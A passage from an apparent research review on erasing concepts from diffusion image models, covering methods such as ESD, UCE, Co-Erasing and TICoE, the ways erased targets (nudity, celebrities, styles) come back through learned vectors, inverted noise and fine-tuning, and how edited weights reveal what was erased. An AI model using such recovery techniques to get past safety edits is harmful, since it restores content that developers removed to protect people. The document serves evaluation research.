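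*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) reports a similar weakness with nine erasure methods and six concepts. Edited models could still reproduce pictures of an erased concept from suitable starting noise, and several quite different noise samples could lead to the same picture. However, starting noise obtained from an image already carries information about that image, so these results are stronger evidence that the edited model can still produce such pictures than of what it retains about the concept.

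The rates in *M-ErasureBench* are higher than those in the study of seven methods, partly because the tests count different things. A detector looks for any dog anywhere in an image, while a classifier may have to rank the exact breed first. The rates behind the averages also vary widely by target. With ordinary prompts, Receler left dogs in 2% of images and automobiles in 51%. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are harder to erase because they vary so much in appearance.

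Their own remedy, IRECE, works during generation. Partway through, it uses attention maps to find where the target is forming and replaces that region with fresh noise:

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ ξ

Here x is the unfinished picture, M is a mask that is 1 over the target and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is the new noise. The edited model then continues without the information the starting noise had supplied for that region. For images inverted with the edited model, this lowered recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% with ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% with Receler, and from 94.9% to 54.4% with UCE. In the sample pictures, airplanes and ships mostly disappeared, while cats and horses turned into something else.

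IRECE depends on finding the target correctly. Saha and colleagues observed that when a horse still appeared after erasure, the edited model's attention for "horse" tended to scatter into the background. Attention maps from the unedited model should locate the target better, but the developer would have to keep that model available. Like other methods that don't change the weights, IRECE also offers little protection once the weights are public.

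### Erasing with pictures as well as words

If an erased concept returns because the edit covered only its name, a natural response is to show the edit what the concept looks like. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* does this with a method called Co-Erasing. The unedited model first generates pictures of the target, 50 for a painter and 200 for an object. Training then uses ESD's formula, but with both the name and one of these pictures in place of the name alone:

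ε₀(z, t, ∅) − η · [ε₀(z, t, c_text, c_image) − ε₀(z, t, ∅)]

The pictures enter through an extra cross-attention branch that developers can discard after training. Since a picture of a church may also contain trees, the method uses the word "church" to pick out the relevant features. In one example it concentrated on the cross and the Gothic windows.

The table shows how often, in percent, learned vectors brought the target back. AdvUnlearn, like ESD, erases with text alone.

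| Target | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Co-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 66 | 48 | 20 |
| Church | 82 | 36 | 16 |
| French horn | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| Garbage truck | 80 | 44 | 14 |
| Picasso's style | 76 | 16 | 10 |

Co-Erasing had the lowest rate for all five targets, averaging 14%, compared with 33% for AdvUnlearn and 81% for ESD. Its lead over AdvUnlearn is small for French horns and Picasso. Every percentage is even, which suggests about 50 trials per target, so the 6-point gap for Picasso is probably three pictures.

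Adding the pictures to MACE made less difference, at least for prompts that named the target. When MACE erased 100 celebrities, a classifier still recognized them in 4.5% of images, and adding Co-Erasing lowered this to 3.1%. For 100 artists, it lowered the average CLIP score for the erased styles from 22.1 to 20.7 and hardly changed the score for other artists. MACE alone had already erased the celebrities almost completely, so the pictures could improve the erasure of styles more.

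In the paper's nudity test, a longer list of words achieved most of the improvement, although the paper argues that words alone are not enough because adding more soon stops helping and harms other pictures. With ESD, using ten related words instead of one cut the success rate of searched prompts from 76% to 30%. The rate fell with every addition, while FID, where lower is better, rose only from 17.3 to 17.8. Co-Erasing, which also uses pictures, lowered the success rate to 17%, with an FID of 18.8.

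### Phones, cameras and umbrellas

*Beyond Text Prompts* found that erasing a concept also did a lot of damage to things that resemble it. The table shows the percentage of the time that edited models still drew each of three similar objects after guns were erased, and each of three similar animals after tench were erased.

| Method | Phone | Camera | Umbrella | Dolphin | Whale | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
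| Unedited model | 98.0 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 100 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| ESD | 79.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| Co-Erasing | 53.1 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 87.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| TICoE | 95.9 | 92.1 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |

After Co-Erasing removed guns, the model failed to draw a camera more than half the time. The pictures of guns probably also trained it to avoid objects with a similar shape, or handheld objects. Co-Erasing's resistance to learned vectors therefore has a drawback, much as STEREO's does. Using pictures to erase hugs could cause the same problem, since every picture would also contain people, arms and faces.

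TICoE, the method introduced in *Beyond Text Prompts*, tries to avoid this cost. A language model writes many phrases for the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and each training step uses a random blend of their vectors:

e = Σ w_i e_i, where every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

The weights keep the blend between the phrases, so it shouldn't take on unrelated meanings. TICoE also uses reference pictures at several scales to help the model distinguish the target from things that resemble it. TICoE again trains with ESD's loss.

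*Beyond Text Prompts* compared the methods on guns, using two kinds of prompts found by search. The figures are the percentages of attempts that brought the erased concept back.

| Method | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20 | 47 |
| UCE | 36 | 8 |
| Co-Erasing | 10 | 15 |
| TICoE | 2 | 4 |

UCE did worst on one search and second best on the other, so one search isn't enough to rank methods reliably, even when all the tests use text. TICoE did best on both and hardly affected the six similar concepts. If this result holds up, TICoE would be an exception to the trade-off between erasing a concept thoroughly and preserving other concepts.

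The evidence for an exception is still weak. TICoE's 2% depends heavily on how many phrases it uses. Versions with 10, 20, 40 and 50 phrases left between 12% and 26% on the same search, and the figure did not rise or fall steadily with the number of phrases, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

Words also seem to matter more than pictures in TICoE. Removing the blended phrases raised the rate on search A from 2% to 38%, while removing the multi-scale treatment of the pictures raised it to 16%. This supports the idea that a single name describes a target badly, but it is weaker evidence that only pictures can fill the gap.

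The main comparisons for TICoE use searched prompts, which are closer to its training than learned vectors or inverted images. STEREO and Receler also did well on text prompts, but other inputs later revealed weaknesses. Co-Erasing has been tested on learned vectors, but its main measures don't include unfinished or inverted images. Tests with those images would be the most useful for both TICoE and Co-Erasing, because training on images of a church should help most when the model receives part of a church image instead of a word.

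## Does bringing a concept back prove that it was still there?

Textual inversion learns a vector from example pictures, and people use it to make a model draw things it has never drawn before, such as their own dog. So when a learned vector brings back an erased church, the model may have kept its ability to draw churches, or the example pictures may have supplied what was missing. The vector could also describe a church through things that the edit left alone, such as towers and arched windows. Tests that fine-tune the edited model on pictures of the target are even weaker evidence that the concept was still there, because fine-tuning changes the weights themselves.

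To find out, researchers would need to run the same search on a model that never had the concept. For churches, this would be a second Stable Diffusion trained the same way but without pictures of churches. If the search succeeded equally often on both models, its success would not be evidence that the edit had left anything behind. If it worked only on the edited model, that model must have kept some trace of the concept. Training a second model for each target would be very expensive, and the closest approximations so far are toy networks and one model trained without art.

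One test already avoids the objection. Adding extra noise during generation brings back some targets without any example pictures. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, it even produced a church in a case where searches for a vector and for words had both failed. CLIP chose the best of several attempts, but choosing among finished pictures can't teach the model anything. (The paper also sketches a proof that extra noise gives an erased concept some chance of appearing. The proof assumes from the start that traces of the concept remain, so it adds no evidence that they do.)

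### Relearning in toy networks

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran the control on networks with only two layers. They trained each network to recognize inputs that satisfy a formula such as

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈)

where each bracketed clause stands for one concept. They then erased a clause with gradient ascent or a task vector. For comparison, they trained a student network to copy the original using only data without the target clause, so the student never learned it.

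All three networks then received more training. The table shows the median number of passes through the data before a network recognized the target clause 80% of the time, with a limit of 60 passes.

| Network | Trained on target examples | Trained on other clauses only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (46% of runs succeeded) | 9 |
| After a task vector | 10 | 14 (83% of runs succeeded) | 10 |
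| Student that never learned the target | 17 | Never | Never |

The student also learned the clause from examples, though more slowly, so a return after training on examples doesn't prove that anything had survived. Training on other clauses separates the networks much better, because only the edited networks regained the target from data that didn't contain it. To do so, they must have used something the edit had left in place.

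The weights support this, because erasure had barely changed the part of each edited network that encoded the target. When Kodama and colleagues trained the task-vector networks on unrelated data, about 99% of the change in the target's weights was along the line of the original edit. For a clause with four variables, a change in a random direction would average about 42% along that line.

The student isn't a perfect control, because it also failed to learn the target when examples of it were mixed with the rest of the data. It may have been slow to learn anything new, which would exaggerate its disadvantage when trained on target examples. These networks also recognize patterns rather than draw them. Task vectors resisted learned vectors well in Stable Diffusion but were the easier of the two edits to reverse here, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to image models.

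### A model trained only on photographs

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image model from scratch on about nine million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found 71 that contained art, mostly sculptures and logos, and no paintings. They used BERT, a text encoder trained only on text, instead of CLIP, which might have brought in some knowledge of what paintings look like.

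They then fine-tuned the model separately on the work of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. People preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of the style to what Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew from the artist's name 76.2% of the time. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on 11 works by the living artist Alan Kenny, who said of the results, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly".

A model originally trained without paintings can therefore learn a style from a few dozen of them. If an edited model imitates Van Gogh after being fine-tuned on his paintings, that is very weak evidence of whether the edit had removed his style.

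Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, draw the stronger conclusion. They fine-tuned models edited with UCE and ESD, partly on small sets of pictures of the erased concept, and found that erased concepts often returned with good visual quality. By their criterion, a model has not genuinely lost a concept if small changes to its weights and prompt give it any chance of producing that concept. The photographic model would fail this test for Van Gogh even though it had never learned his style.

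Textual inversion gave a different result. Ren and colleagues searched for a vector that would make the photographic model produce images in Van Gogh's style and didn't find one, though the same search worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is the closest anyone has come to the right control, and it suggests that a learned vector mostly draws on what the weights already contain. StyleAligned, which copies a style from a reference picture without any training, also did worse on the photographic model, with a style score of 0.22 compared with 0.47 on Stable Diffusion.

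The evidence from textual inversion is thin, though. It covers one artist, and Ren and colleagues show pictures without giving a success rate. Their model also lacks every painter's work, whereas a Stable Diffusion model without Van Gogh would still have Monet, Gauguin and Munch. A vector that can't reproduce Van Gogh's style from photographs might still reproduce it from other painters' brushwork. A better control would be a model trained on plenty of art but none by Van Gogh or his imitators.

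How quickly a concept returns may be more informative than whether it returns. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) gave differently edited models the same kind of brief training on a few pictures of the target. It calls forgetting "short-term" if the concept comes back quickly and "long-term" if it comes back slowly. In the nudity test, this training raised the detection rate from 20% to 68% in the model edited with ESD, but only from 9% to 25% in the one edited with MACE. The two edited models had almost identical image quality on everyday captions, so it is reasonable to think that ESD had left more of the concept behind.

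Slow recovery can also mean that the edit has badly damaged the model. After EraseDiff, the rate rose only from 0% to 7%, but the model's FID on everyday captions was 233, compared with 17 for the unedited model. A model that can barely generate usable images will probably be slow to relearn any concept. Without a comparison model that never had the target, it is also impossible to tell how much of the 25% after MACE was recovery and how much was new learning.

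### When the new pictures don't show the target

The objection is much weaker if a concept returns after training on pictures of other things. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) tested this with one object and one style. They fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in stages, starting with images close in meaning to the target and moving to less related ones. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 3 to avoid contamination from the original model. The table shows the first checkpoint, numbered from 0 to 9, at which the target had returned, defined as a classifier accuracy of at least 30% and a CLIP score close to the original model's.

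| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 1 | 6 |
| ESD-x | 4 | Did not return |
| UCE | Not erased to begin with | Did not return |
| Receler | Did not return | Did not return |

Aladawi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a style is spread over many parts of the network, so more of them have to change before it comes back. One golf ball and one painter are too few examples to establish this, though it may be right. The order of the images may also matter, because another kind of ball is probably more like a golf ball than another painter is like Van Gogh.

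ESD-x held up better than ESD-u after fine-tuning on other pictures, although learned vectors recovered about twice as many targets after ESD-x as after ESD-u. Searching for a vector tests whether there is a way around the edit, while fine-tuning tests how easily further training undoes it.

Their remedy is a further 100 training steps, restricted to avoid disturbing what the model uses to draw similar things. After erasure with ESD-u, the golf ball returned at checkpoint 1 without the remedy. With it, the golf ball returned at checkpoint 4 when the similar things were ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, but at checkpoint 2 when they were tennis balls, footballs and basketballs. Looking like a golf ball evidently mattered more than being used in sport. It is unclear why the remedy works, since the restriction applies only to those 100 steps, not to the later fine-tuning. For Van Gogh,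 the peak classifier accuracy fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, which counts as complete protection only because the threshold was 30%.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *Unstable Unlearning*, which includes people among the erased concepts. In the main test, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on 250 pictures of ten others, including Jimmy Carter and Elizabeth Taylor. They ran similar tests on Iron Man and on three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds). The table shows how often the target was recognizable, in percent, before and after fine-tuning for four of the seven methods.

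| Method | People before | People after | Iron Man before | Iron Man after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The result for people after ESD is the best evidence that an erased concept can survive. Andrew Garfield was one of the erased celebrities. If his name produces his face again after the model is trained on pictures of other celebrities, such as Jimmy Carter, the details must have been in the model all along, because those pictures contain no information about Garfield's face. Possibly ESD damaged the model's ability to draw famous people in general, and training on ten of them repaired it for the rest.

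Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities, but this doesn't mean that characters are easier to remove. Iron Man was the only character tested, while the 100 celebrities were erased together, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that more concepts returned after ESD when they erased more at once.

UCE's targets hardly returned after fine-tuning, but learned vectors brought back most of the objects it had erased, so a concept that doesn't return after fine-tuning may still be in the model. Fine-tuning can also make an erased target appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In a few cases, a prompt for an airplane produced an erased automobile, though unrequested targets appeared for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method.

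Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified, linear diffusion model. Let C be the directions that the erased concept used to occupy and S the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They derive a lower limit on the size of the push into C:

2 √(1 − α) · √γ

Here α falls as the picture gets noisier, and γ is the smallest overlap between any direction in S and the directions in C. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. But a single direction in S with no overlap makes γ zero, and therefore the limit zero.

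More importantly, the proof assumes that the erasure was perfect and left nothing in C. Anything that appears there afterwards must have been newly learned, so the theorem describes relearning, not survival of the original concept. It could explain how a model regains some general ability, but not how it regains Andrew Garfield's face from pictures of other people.

### Survival in the starting noise

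Inverted images raise another form of the relearning question. Rusanovsky defines a model's memory of a concept as the ability to generate it, whether that ability comes from training images or from generalization. By this definition, a model can "remember" a concept that was not in its training images.

After inverting a picture of the target, the test checks whether the resulting noise is the kind a model would ordinarily start from. The measure is a ratio:

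distance from ordinary noise, for pictures of the target ÷ the same distance, for everyday photographs

A ratio of 1 means that the model can generate churches from noise as ordinary as the noise for everyday photographs. A high ratio would suggest that the edit has made churches less accessible. The highest ratio for any method and concept was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many edited models had ratios similar to the unedited model's, and some ratios were below 1.

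The edits therefore did little to stop the models from producing such pictures. But the starting noise comes from a finished picture, so this is weak evidence of what the models retain about churches. Running the test on the photographic model with paintings by Van Gogh would show how much the procedure can reconstruct on its own. If that model reconstructed them equally well, success on the test would not be evidence that a model had retained his style.

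### What recovery means for each kind of concept

Nobody has run the control separately for styles, faces and relations, so the differences between them are a matter of reasoning.

A style is relatively easy to rebuild because its colours and textures also occur elsewhere. Ren and colleagues traced which training images had most influenced their model's imitations. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings from the small fine-tuning set, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, they were ordinary photographs. Recovering a style by fine-tuning on the artist's work is therefore weak evidence that the style survived erasure. Recovering it with a learned vector is better evidence, though the vector may combine the styles of similar painters.

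A face depends on details that general knowledge can't supply, so a model can't infer Andrew Garfield's face from knowing how to draw men with dark hair. If his name brings his face back after the model is retrained only on other people, his likeness had survived the erasure. A test that uses photographs of him is weaker evidence, because the likeness could have come from the photographs. Everyday objects are probably harder to rebuild than styles but easier than faces, because a model can assemble a passable church from a tower, a pointed roof and a cross. Superman is also easier to rebuild than a real person, since people recognize him largely by his costume.

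A useful model should still be able to draw two people, their arms and similar poses after hugging is erased. If it can, a suitable input can probably get it to combine them into a hug, even if its training data contained no hugs. Recovering a hug from example pictures would therefore show mainly that the edit had left those abilities intact. It would be better evidence that the concept had survived if the model responded to the word "hugging" again after further training on pictures without hugs. For a combination such as a child drinking wine, the edit is meant to preserve the parts, so the combination's return shows that the edit failed to keep them apart, but it shows little about whether the model had stored the combination itself.

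The only figures that compare entities with relations come from Jiang and colleagues, who tested a recovery method on concepts erased with EraseAnything. Their method raised the rate for entities from 25.4% to 95.3% and the rate for relations from 40.4% to 68.5%. The lower final rate for relations doesn't show that EraseAnything removed them more thoroughly, because relations had the higher rate before recovery and the rates for unedited Flux are missing.

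The estimate for relations depends heavily on the missing starting rate, which is how often CLIP recognized the relation in unedited pictures. Recovery would have restored 47% of what the edit took away if that rate was 100%, but 95% if it was 70%. The higher figure is about the same as for entities with a starting rate of 100%. CLIP is poor at judging relations, so the lower starting rate is quite plausible.

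### What the edit gives away

Edited weights can reveal which concept was erased, even if the concept never returns. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare an edited model with the public original to estimate which concepts the developer erased and how many. Their software takes seconds, generates no pictures and doesn't require knowledge of the erasure method. They report high accuracy on image and video models, with lists of up to tens of thousands of candidate words.

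UCE's formula suggests why this is possible. It builds the change to each matrix from the target's text vector, so the change can reveal which word was erased. It doesn't show whether the concept survives, since complete removal would alter the weights too.

People who asked a developer to erase their likeness are the most exposed. The original model may be able to draw thousands of celebrities, and comparing its weights with the edited ones could reveal the few who wanted protection. A company that keeps the edited weights on its own servers avoids this. Deng and colleagues also assume that the target is in their list of candidates, so "hugging" would probably be easier to identify than a whole phrase such as "a child drinking wine".
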